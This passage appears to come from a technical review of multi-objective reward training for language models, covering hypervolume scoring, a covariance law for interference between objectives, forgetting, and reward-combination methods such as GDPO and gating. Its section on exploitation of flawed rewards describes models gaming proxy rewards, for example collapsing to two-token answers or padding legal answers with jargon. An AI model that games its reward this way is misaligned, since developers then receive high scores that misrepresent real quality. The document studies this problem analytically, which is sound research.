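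MH's zero also depends on the other variants in the comparison. If MH and MoMHa were the only two, MH would contribute about 0.02, because it averaged 522 tokens per example and MoMHa averaged 629. MoMHa would contribute about 0.11. These estimates use the published averages and a reference point of zero on every axis. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that hypervolume is submodular, which means that adding models to a set can lower a member's contribution or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. A variant that contributes zero in a comparison of 15 may therefore contribute something in a comparison of two.

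The paper gives better evidence for including safety and tokens. Removing only the safety instructions lowered the safety score from 0.781 to 0.716. Removing only the token penalty raised average use from 572 to 641 tokens and lowered accuracy from 0.539 to 0.512. Each comparison changes one part of the system, so the cause is much clearer than for MH.

### Is zero the right verdict?

There is a strong case for giving a specialist zero when another model equals or dominates it, because anyone who wants more of every listed objective will do at least as well with the other model, however they weight the objectives. The specialist gets zero for any reference point that lies below both models.

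The argument assumes that the list of objectives is complete and that the averages match the intended use. Someone who only needs entity recognition has no reason to care about MH's average over 17 kinds of task. The argument also assumes that both models are available on the same terms and that the measured differences are real. A specialist that trails by 0.001 on every objective could easily score higher on a new set of prompts.

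A zero caused by the reference point means only that the model failed to exceed a chosen minimum on at least one measure. Zero can still be the right score. A company replacing a deployed assistant might refuse any model that is less safe than the current one, however much its style had improved. But the base model's score is seldom a real requirement on every measure. Few people choosing an image generator would reject one because its DeQA score had fallen by 0.01 on a five-point scale.

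A specialist scores zero whether it falls slightly or far below the reference point on another reward. Wang and Pang's text-rendering specialist, which replaced whole scenes with words on a flat background, would also score zero with the base model as the reference point.

The text-rendering specialist in *APEX* would be the best choice for some users. Suppose they judge models by a weighted sum of the four scores, scaled as in the paper. With equal weights, the APEX model comes first. If text rendering gets more than about 36% of the weight and the other three measures share the rest equally, the specialist comes first.

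### Diagnosing a zero

1. Check whether the figure is an own hypervolume or an exclusive contribution, and whether it is an exact zero or a small number rounded down. An exact zero for own hypervolume always comes from the reference point.
2. Subtract the reference point from each of the specialist's scores. If any result is zero or negative, record which objective it is and how large the shortfall is compared with the measurement error.
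3. Move the reference point below every score in the data and recalculate the exclusive contribution. If it becomes positive, the original reference point caused the zero. If it stays at zero, another model equals or dominates the specialist.
4. In that case, find the other model and list the difference on every objective. If no such model exists, the published scores are probably not the points that went into the calculation.
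5. Repeat the comparison on resampled sets of prompts, and with separate scores for tasks that the original analysis averaged together. If the zero often disappears, it is weak evidence against the specialist.

Splitting an average into many objectives makes it harder for one model to dominate another. Almost any model can get a nonzero score this way, so the split should reflect differences that users care about.

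### What to report beside hypervolume

The diagnosis needs the raw scores and, as with any use of hypervolume, results from several reference points fixed in advance. *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026) warns that a reference point much further away on one objective than on another can be used to influence which solution wins. For instance, lowering the reference point on the objectives a specialist neglected widens the specialist's margins there and increases its contribution.

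The additive epsilon indicator needs no reference point. It is the smallest amount that must be added to every score in one set so that, for each model in a second set, some model in the first is at least as good on every objective. To apply it to one specialist, compare the rest of the set with that specialist alone:

$$\varepsilon(p)=\min_{q\in S\setminus\{p\}}\;\max_k\,(p_k-q_k)$$

This indicator is the largest loss on any one objective after switching from the specialist to its best replacement. If it is zero or negative, another model equals or dominates the specialist. For the text-rendering specialist in *APEX*, it is 0.04. For the specialists from Jang and colleagues, with the base model among the possible replacements, it is 0.129 for verification, 0.110 for efficiency, 0.057 for reasoning correctness and 0.030 for conciseness. Hypervolume measured from the base model was zero for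 all four. The indicator requires objectives with comparable scales, and it ignores every objective except the one with the largest loss.

Expected utility asks how well a set serves users with different priorities. For each set of weights $w$, take the model with the highest weighted sum, then average that sum over a range of weights:

$$\mathrm{EU}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{p\in S}\sum_k w_k\,p_k\Big]$$

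A specialist's value is the amount by which expected utility falls when the specialist is removed from the set. In the set of A, B and J, with every split of the weight between the two objectives equally likely, removing A lowers expected utility by 0.0875. Removing J doesn't change it, because A or B has a higher weighted sum than J at every split. Yet a user who judged each model by its weaker score would choose J. Expected utility can therefore also give misleading zeros, in this case to balanced models.

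The range of weights also needs to include those that a specialist's intended users would choose. Mukherjee and Tanjim ranked their variants by weighted sums that put 40% to 70% of the weight on accuracy. MoMHa came first on the synthetic tasks and second on the public benchmarks at every weight they tried. With all the weight on accuracy, DSPy would come first on the synthetic tasks, by 0.542 to 0.539.

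## Why training on one reward lowers others

A specialist's reward puts no direct pressure on the other objectives, but training on it can still lower their scores. Training changes which outputs the model produces, and outputs that score well on the reward tend to differ from the rest in other ways too. Lu and Jiang (2026) express this as a formula in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*.

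### The covariance law

The derivation uses an idealized training step. For one prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ and $s(y)$ the score that training tries to raise. For a specialist, $s$ is its single reward. The step moves to the distribution $q$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[s]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

This is the usual KL-penalized objective with the current model as the reference. The step size $\eta$ controls how far the model may move. Setting the derivative to zero for each output, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

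$$p^{+}(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{\eta s}\big]$$

The step therefore multiplies each output's probability by exp(step size × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s}\approx 1+\eta s$ and $Z\approx 1+\eta\bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the mean score, so

$$p^{+}(y)\approx p(y)\,\big(1+\eta\,(s(y)-\bar s)\big)$$

Averaging any other reward $r$ over the new distribution gives the covariance law:

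$$\mathbb{E}_{p^{+}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[r\,(s-\bar s)\big]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p}(r,s)$$

The error is of order $\eta^2$. With many prompts, the change is the average of the covariances within each prompt.

A specialist's own reward rises because the reward's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative. Another objective rises if outputs with above-average rewards tend to score above average on it too, and falls if they tend to score below average. Covariance is symmetric, so if a small step on brevity lowers accuracy, an equal step on accuracy lowers brevity by the same amount.

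PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Lu and Jiang show that clipping leaves the direction of change the same if the clipped part of the update is small enough.

### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a maths question, and training rewards only brevity, with a step size of 1.

| Answer | Brevity | Probability before | Probability × exp(brevity) | Probability after |
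|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7328 | 0.433 |
| Short and correct | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2226 | 0.131 |
| Short and wrong | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7379 | 0.436 |
| Total | | 1 | 1.6933 | 1 |

Accuracy starts at 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.70 and falls to (0.7328 + 0.2226) / 1.6933 = 0.564. To get the law's prediction, we need three averages:

- accuracy: 0.70
- brevity: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.47
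- accuracy times brevity: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20

The covariance between accuracy and brevity is 0.20 − 0.70 × 0.47 = −0.129, so the law predicts that accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.571, close to the exact result. Accuracy falls because most of this model's correct answers are long. Brevity rises from 0.47 to 0.584.

If the reward instead counts brevity only when the answer is correct, the scores become 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and the total weight is 0.7328 + 0.2226 + 0.3 = 1.2554. Accuracy rises to 0.9554 / 1.2554 = 0.761. The law predicts 0.76, since the covariance is now 0.20 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.06.

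Brevity rises only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.474, because the short correct answers that become more common partly replace short wrong ones, which were even briefer. The law wrongly predicts a fall to 0.464, since the covariance of brevity with the new score is 0.088 − 0.47 × 0.20 = −0.006. At a step size of 1, the terms that the law ignores can outweigh an effect this small.

### Why the sign can flip

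The covariance depends on the model's current outputs, so it changes during training. The covariance between brevity and the score is initially −0.006, which implies that brevity will fall. After one step with the second reward it is +0.014, and brevity rises from then on. After five steps accuracy is 0.96 and brevity is 0.67. If training continues, the model ends up giving only short correct answers, with an accuracy of 1 and a brevity of 0.8.

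Training on one reward can also raise another at first and then lower it. Take a different model that gives long wrong answers with probability 0.6, short correct ones with probability 0.3 and very short wrong ones with probability 0.1, with brevity scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Brevity now has a covariance of +0.105 with accuracy, because most of the wrong answers are long. Rewarding brevity alone raises accuracy from 0.30 to 0.61 in five steps. By then the long answers have almost gone, and further training mainly replaces short correct answers with very short wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 0.29 after twenty steps and eventually to zero.

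Lu and Jiang saw similar patterns when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on single rewards, using problems from MATH-500. The model started with an accuracy of 2%. A reward for clarity, which checked for a boxed answer and signs of step-by-step structure, raised accuracy to about 48%, but accuracy then fell to 13%. A reward for conciseness gave a point to any response shorter than the average so far, so the target kept shrinking. The model ended up giving two-token responses, with an accuracy of zero. Training on accuracy alone raised accuracy to 54% and clarity from 3% to 89%.

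A reward can fall during training even when its covariance with the total score, averaged over the whole run, is positive. In joint runs with equally weighted rewards, this happened to the pass rate on coding problems, which fell from 0.57 to 0.42, and to the share of a reference summary that the model's summaries covered, which fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Lu and Jiang explain this by pointing out that the law describes only a single update. That can't be the whole explanation, because a run consists of single updates and a series of small rises can't add up to a fall. Real updates must differ from the idealized one. They may be too large for a first-order estimate, and because outputs share the same parameters, making one more likely also changes the probabilities of the others. An average over the whole run can also hide a few damaging steps, and the summaries lost nearly half their coverage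 within the first ten steps.

The law gives the direction of the next small change but not the cause of a loss, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A loss may come from a real trade-off, exploitation of a flawed reward, or forgetting abilities that the training data did not exercise. More than one of these causes can be present in the same run.

### Testing for a real trade-off

A negative covariance does not show that two objectives conflict. In the first example, brevity and accuracy had a covariance of −0.129, yet a model that always gave the short correct answer would score higher than the starting model on both. Only the last 0.1 of brevity requires a loss of accuracy.

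Researchers can test for a real trade-off by training repeatedly from the same base model with different learning rates, batch sizes, stopping points and seeds, and looking for a run that scores as well as the single-reward specialist on its reward but lowers the other rewards less. If a wide search finds no such run, a real trade-off becomes more plausible.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) ran this kind of search for supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose the right software tools and arguments, then tested its general abilities. A run with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use than the run with the highest tool-use score, but 9.27 points higher on the general tests. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so 1.03 points is one example on average. Anyone who had picked the run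 with the highest tool-use score would have concluded that learning to use tools greatly reduces general abilities.

The search doesn't rule out a trade-off at the extreme. In the other experiments too, gaining the last few points on the new task could greatly reduce general ability, even with a training method designed to prevent forgetting.

### Exploitation of a flawed reward

Most rewards are proxies for something harder to measure. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking as a rise in the proxy score while the score from a more reliable "gold" measure gets worse. Wang and Pang's text-rendering specialist, whose images have flat backgrounds, is an example.

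The classic study is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used a gold reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked both scores as the models moved away from their starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

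$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence from the initial model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then declines. By the formula, it is back at its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times as large as at the peak, or when the KL is about 7.4 times as large. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but brought no measurable improvement in the gold score.

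Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits direct preference optimization and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds that the gold score similarly rises and then falls when a judge model scores answers against a list of criteria. On a medical test unlike the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On a science test, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4%.

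Accuracy can also fall almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, as its proxy reward rose. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. On a set of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong during training, and only 4 went from wrong to right.

An inaccurate reward doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant for every output. It still ranks all the outputs correctly, so it does no harm. The damage depends on which outputs the errors favour. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter most. In its simulations, a proxy that ranked only the top 10% of outputs correctly did almost as well as a perfect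 reward once training had moved the model a moderate distance. When the errors were among the highest-scoring outputs, performance looked acceptable at first and then collapsed.

This follows from the exponential weighting in the training step. After many steps, the outputs with the highest scores have nearly all the probability, however rare they were initially. In the second example above, the brevity reward correctly ranks short correct answers above long wrong ones. Its only error is to rank very short wrong answers highest, but this eventually drives accuracy to zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an exact formula for the loss from using a proxy, in which the gap between the proxy and gold rewards also appears in an exponential.

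One can test for exploitation by scoring outputs during training with a better measure of the quality that the reward stands for, using the same kind of prompts as in training. If the reward rises while the better measure falls, the model is exploiting the reward. Another check takes less work and can be done before training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) measures the correlation between proxy and expert scores on the model's own outputs, because a positive correlation should mean that training on the proxy raises the expert score. This applies the covariance law to a proxy and its target, and it has the same weakness. The correlation can change once training begins, so the check needs repeating during the run. When the team used a proxy that predicted only a numerical score, over-optimization began within 200 steps, even after they had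 updated the proxy with new expert scores.

If the test shows that the model is exploiting the reward, the reward needs fixing. Zhang and colleagues found that separating length from quality did not reliably prevent reward hacking. Combining an overall preference score with scores for several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, worked better in their reinforcement learning runs.

### Forgetting and distance from the base model

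A model can lose an ability even when its reward is accurate. The idealized step changes only the answers to the training prompts, but in a real network all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that improves answers to maths questions may also change how the model writes code.

Forgetting is the likely cause when a model improves at the trained task, by a measure its reward did not use, but gets worse on prompts unlike those in training. Adding a small share of training examples that exercise the lost ability can confirm this. If the ability returns and the trained reward barely falls, the training data was too narrow. Ouyang and colleagues added GPT-3's original training text, and Song and colleagues added unanswerable questions.

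In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO to train dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost far more at the same level of skill on the new task.

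The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base and trained models on prompts from the new task. This divergence is averaged over the base model's outputs, while the usual training penalty is averaged over the trained model's. Most of the evidence comes from a small image classifier that learned to tell odd digits from even ones and gradually forgot how to recognize clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained.

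| Predictor, in the image classifier | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL, averaged over the base model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL, averaged over the trained model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight changes (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Size of the changes in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

For the language models, the first of these explained 71% of the variation.

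Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model because it reweights answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, it converges to the perfectly accurate model closest to the starting one. In the first three-answer example, a correctness reward would remove the wrong answers and keep the long and short correct answers in their original ratio of six to one. The KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over the trained model's outputs, would be log(1/0.7) = 0.36. Supervised fine-tuning on short correct answers could also reach perfect accuracy, but it would drop the long answers, and the divergence would be log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

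The algorithm seems to matter less than the size of the divergence. When the team fine-tuned the image classifier on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The team does not know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts other abilities. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proposes one mechanism, based on a simple linear model. Example answers have a style as well as a meaning, and fitting the style can shift the boundary the model had learned earlier between right and wrong answers.

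Later papers have confirmed parts of this account and weakened others. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that GRPO caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across its runs was only 0.52. One fine-tuned Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks. A Llama model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing. The two runs used different models and tasks, so their KL values may not be comparable. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that the correlation was moderate and positive on one dataset and often negative on another, though it had only six runs for each combination of model and task.

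*TMS* (2026) proves that if scores run from 0 to 1, the average change on a held-out task is at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over that task's prompts. If the KL divergence is 0.005 on each prompt, the average score can't change by more than 0.1. Applying this bound requires measuring the divergence on the held-out task's prompts, whereas the rule from *RL's Razor* uses prompts from the new task. A small divergence on the new task's prompts doesn't limit how much scores on other tasks can change.

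This may partly explain why a KL penalty helped in dFlowGRPO but did not prevent the losses that Ouyang and colleagues saw. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO caused similarly little forgetting with and without a penalty in most of their comparisons, and they attribute its advantage to training on the model's own current outputs.

Joshi and colleagues dispute that explanation. They repeated the training of Llama-3.1-8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen supervised fine-tuning cause the most forgetting. With different settings, including a lower learning rate, fine-tuning matched GRPO on MMLU and caused essentially no forgetting elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model then learned less. Joshi and colleagues generally used smaller batches as well, which allow more updates in the same two passes through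 the data. Their result shows that training on outside examples need not cause much forgetting. It is still consistent with the link between forgetting and distance, because smaller updates probably keep the model closer to its starting point.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting within the trained subject. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual problems during GRPO and found that models became unable to solve some problems they could solve before training. Replaying the models' earlier successful answers reduced this forgetting.

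### Why the same training harms one model and not another

In Lu and Jiang's joint training runs on maths, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models fell from its peak under nearly every method of combining the rewards, but the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell under only one. One possible reason, based on the covariance law, is that models that produce different outputs have different covariances. In the two examples above, the same brevity reward lowered accuracy for a model whose long answers were correct, but at first raised it for one whose long answers were wrong.

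Lu and Jiang add an explanation based on where training can get stuck. Let $V$ be the model's average total score on a prompt and $V^*$ the best possible value. They ask when

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2\ge\mu\,(V^*-V)$$

holds for a positive $\mu$. If it does, the gradient can vanish only at the best value, so training can't stall on a plateau below it. Their formula is

$$\mu=\frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,s^*\gamma-2B\sigma_{\max}\right)$$

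where $p^*$ is the probability of the best answer, $s^*$ is its score, $B$ is a limit on the size of any score, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that a small parameter change can move the model's raw token scores. The quantity $\gamma$ is larger when the parameter changes that favour each token of an answer reinforce one another. In plain words, training should go well if three conditions hold:

- The model already gives the best answer fairly often.
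- That answer earns a high total score.
- Making one token of an answer more likely helps with the other tokens instead of working against them.

Lu and Jiang suggest that when these conditions fail, training may settle on answers that do well only on the easy objectives. They have not shown that this explains the difference between the Qwen models, because the quantities behind the third condition take too much computation to calculate for a modern language model. Even with a positive $\mu$, the score on one objective can fall while the total rises.

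A more serious problem with the theorem comes from its proof's assumption that no token has a probability above $1-\varepsilon$ until the model is optimal. An answer of $L$ tokens then has a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^L$, so $p^*/(1-p^*)$ is below $1/(\varepsilon L)$. By definition, $\gamma$ is at most $\sqrt{2L}\,\varepsilon\,\sigma_{\max}$, and $s^*$ is at most $B$. The first term in the brackets is therefore less than $\sqrt{2/L}\,B\sigma_{\max}$, which is smaller than the $2B\sigma_{\max}$ subtracted from it. So $\mu$ is negative for every model that meets the assumptions, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The three conditions are best treated as hypotheses.

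How much a model forgets when trained on one task can be hard to predict. *CFA* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text. After training on a navigation task, the 4-billion-parameter model lost at most about 1 to 2 points on any other benchmark. The 2-billion-parameter model lost 40.5 points on one benchmark, and the 8-billion-parameter model's largest losses were between 15 and 23 points. Size alone therefore doesn't predict forgetting, and neither does accuracy before training. The 4-billion-parameter model started with nearly the same accuracy on navigation (27.6%) and a puzzle task (27.5%), but training on the puzzles caused severe forgetting. *CFA* suggests looking instead at how far the model's initial accuracy is above chance.

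The loss also depends on how training changes the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained models on maths problems with reinforcement learning and tested them on AIME with their long reasoning mode on. Updating all the weights of Qwen3-14B lowered its score from 0.458 to 0.222. Models trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, showed no change beyond the measured noise. The damage to the fully trained model could go unnoticed in tests without the reasoning mode.

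## Training one model on several rewards

A developer unwilling to accept a specialist's losses on the neglected objectives can add those objectives to the reward and train once. The simplest way to combine the rewards is a weighted sum.

### Weighted sums and their blind spot

Take the models A (0.90, 0.45), B (0.45, 0.90) and J (0.60, 0.60) from the worked example on hypervolume. If the first objective has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, the totals are:

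- A: $0.45+0.45w$
- B: $0.90-0.45w$
- J: $0.60$

A beats J whenever $w$ is above 1/3, and B beats J whenever $w$ is below 2/3. Every $w$ meets at least one of these conditions, so J is never the best model, even though neither A nor B dominates it. As $w$ rises from 0 to 1, the best model switches directly from B to A at 0.5.

On a plot with one objective per axis, points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Finding the highest total is like sliding a ruler in from the top right, at that slope, until it touches a model. J lies below the straight line between A and B, so the ruler always touches A or B before J. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this geometry to argue against fixed weights, which cannot reach the parts of a front that curve inwards.

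The blind spot matters less for average scores. Tossing a coin to send each prompt to A or B would give an average of 0.675 on each objective, higher than J's score on either. Mixing two models in other proportions reaches every point on the line between them, so a front that includes all such mixtures has no inward curves. But a coin toss doesn't help someone who needs every answer to be acceptable on both objectives, because each answer would still come from a model that is weak on one of them.

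That person needs a different rule, such as Tchebycheff scalarization, which depends only on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. With an ideal of 1 on both objectives and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.55 for both A and B and 0.40 for J, so J ranks first.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Weights also don't fully control how much each reward influences training. A right and a wrong answer differ by 1 on correctness but may differ by only 0.1 on brevity. With equal weights, correctness would then decide nearly every comparison. GRPO adds another distortion by dividing the total reward by its standard deviation within the group.

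Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two outputs and two rewards, each of which is 0 or 1. If the outputs' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the better output has earned both rewards instead of one, but the advantages are the same. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of outputs.)

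Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_{i}=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}$$

$r_{i,k}$ is output $i$'s score on reward $k$, and the mean and standard deviation come from the group's scores on that reward. When the totals are 0 and 2, each reward contributes −0.71 and +0.71, so the advantages become −1.41 and +1.41. When the totals are 0 and 1, the outputs tie on one reward, which contributes nothing, and the advantages stay at −0.71 and +0.71. A second normalization over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

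GDPO can still lose information. Suppose three outputs score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so each totals 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because its normalized scores for the two rewards, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), cancel exactly. The paper nevertheless presents this as a case where GDPO keeps a signal.

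In the experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO trained on summed rewards. One task was calling software tools, with rewards for correct calls and for the required format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, against 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct format.

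The maths results are more mixed. The team trained three models with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In all 15 comparisons (three models on five benchmarks), GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, so the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms GRPO" is too strong for accuracy. Both methods left all three models less accurate on the AIME 2024 competition than they were before training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, fell from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO and to 54.6% with GRPO.

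Other developers have adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent, and *APE* (2026, unrelated to the prompt optimizer of that name) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for image generators.

### Gates and constraints

When one reward is much easier than another, training tends to raise the easy one first, whatever their weights. In the maths runs that Liu and colleagues plotted for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. When they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

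A gate gives the developer more control by paying for the lesser quality only once the greater one is met:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is correct and within the limit}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If every answer to a question is wrong, the gated reward gives no reason to shorten them. If every answer is correct, only length separates them. These are the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

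| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ungated length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ungated length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy with both methods, but it also made more answers run over the limit. With GDPO and the gate, the model finished slightly more accurate than it started, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the gain is less than one problem on average. The evidence that the gate prevented a loss of accuracy is stronger than the evidence that the model improved.

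Developers can also set a floor under a quality instead of rewarding it, as Wang and Pang did for image quality.

Gates also have drawbacks. A gate protects only the quality it checks, so the model can still learn to give correct answers that are brief but unclear. If the gate applies to every other reward, the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answers, even when some attempts are much better reasoned than others.

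### When a joint run acts like a specialist

Including an objective in the reward doesn't guarantee that the model will improve on it. Jang and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter base model on three rewards together: correctness, the judge's average grade for reasoning, and conciseness. They ran GDPO with equal weights, then with correctness weighted 5 times and 25 times as heavily as each of the others. In a fourth run, they multiplied the weighted sum by correctness, so that a wrong answer earned nothing. The table also includes their efficiency specialist for comparison.

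| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning correctness | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.7109 | 0.7551 | 0.6501 | 0.6429 | 0.7847 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 0.5592 | 0.6052 | 0.4237 | 0.7759 | 0.8858 |
| GDPO, correctness 5 to 1 | 0.6074 | 0.6644 | 0.5010 | 0.7540 | 0.8623 |
| GDPO, correctness 25 to 1 | 0.7004 | 0.7583 | 0.6002 | 0.6932 | 0.8104 |
| Correctness gate, equal weights | 0.7340 | 0.7866 | 0.6545 | 0.6860 | 0.7987 |
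| Efficiency specialist | 0.6285 | 0.6881 | 0.5008 | 0.7827 | 0.8402 |

The equal-weight joint run in effect trained the model for brevity. It cut the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.559. Accuracy fell more than it did for the efficiency specialist, even though the joint run's reward included correctness and the specialist's did not.

Normalization probably contributed to this. On the paper's conciseness scale, an answer of 4,096 tokens scores 0.90 and one of 16,384 tokens scores 0.75. Suppose the short answer is wrong and the long one is right. Adding the raw scores for correctness and conciseness gives the right answer 1.75 and the wrong one 0.90. GDPO rescales both differences to the same size, so with equal weights they cancel, and only the reasoning grade can separate the two answers. When all the answers to a question are right, or all are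 wrong, correctness has no effect, but the length differences still count in full.

Weighting correctness 25 to 1 brought accuracy back to 0.700 and the average length to 13,300 tokens. After 300 steps of training, accuracy was still about a point below the base model's. The gated run beat the base model on all five measures, with an accuracy of 0.734.

This doesn't show that gates are better than GDPO, because the two can be combined. Liu and colleagues recommend a gate when one reward is much easier than another, but Jang and colleagues gave GDPO an ungated conciseness reward. Their gated run also differed in normalizing the total reward instead of each reward separately. Each result comes from one training run, in a paper that proposes a rival method.

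### Nine ways to combine rewards

A more sophisticated rule for combining rewards might fix the problem if crude weighting were its only cause. Lu and Jiang compared nine algorithms on the same training problems. Five combine the rewards: a fixed weighted sum, a Lagrangian method, Tchebycheff scalarization, PAMA and dynamic reward weighting. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, compute a separate gradient for each objective and combine the gradients.

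Dynamic reward weighting shows how such methods try to help. Lu and colleagues compute each objective's gradient and measure how well it agrees with the sum of all the gradients:

$$I_i=\Big\langle\nabla J_i,\;\sum_k\nabla J_k\Big\rangle$$

They then multiply the objective's weight by an exponential of this quantity and rescale the weights to add up to 1. An objective gains weight if learning it also helps the others, or if its own gradient is still large. In their GRPO run on MATH-500, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. The models on the resulting front averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens. The best of three fixed weightings matched that accuracy but used 831 tokens.

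Lu and Jiang's broader comparison was less encouraging. They trained models on accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved. Their 30 runs on MATH-500 covered the nine algorithms and a new method of their own, and 19 showed interference. Accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19, and 18 of them used the two Qwen2.5 models. On both of those models, all nine algorithms except PAMA lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy from their peak, and PAMA avoided the loss only because it never learned the task.

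On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by contrast, only the fixed weighted sum caused interference. Larger models also differed, with accuracy falling from its peak on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Ministral-8B but not on Qwen3-8B-Base. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

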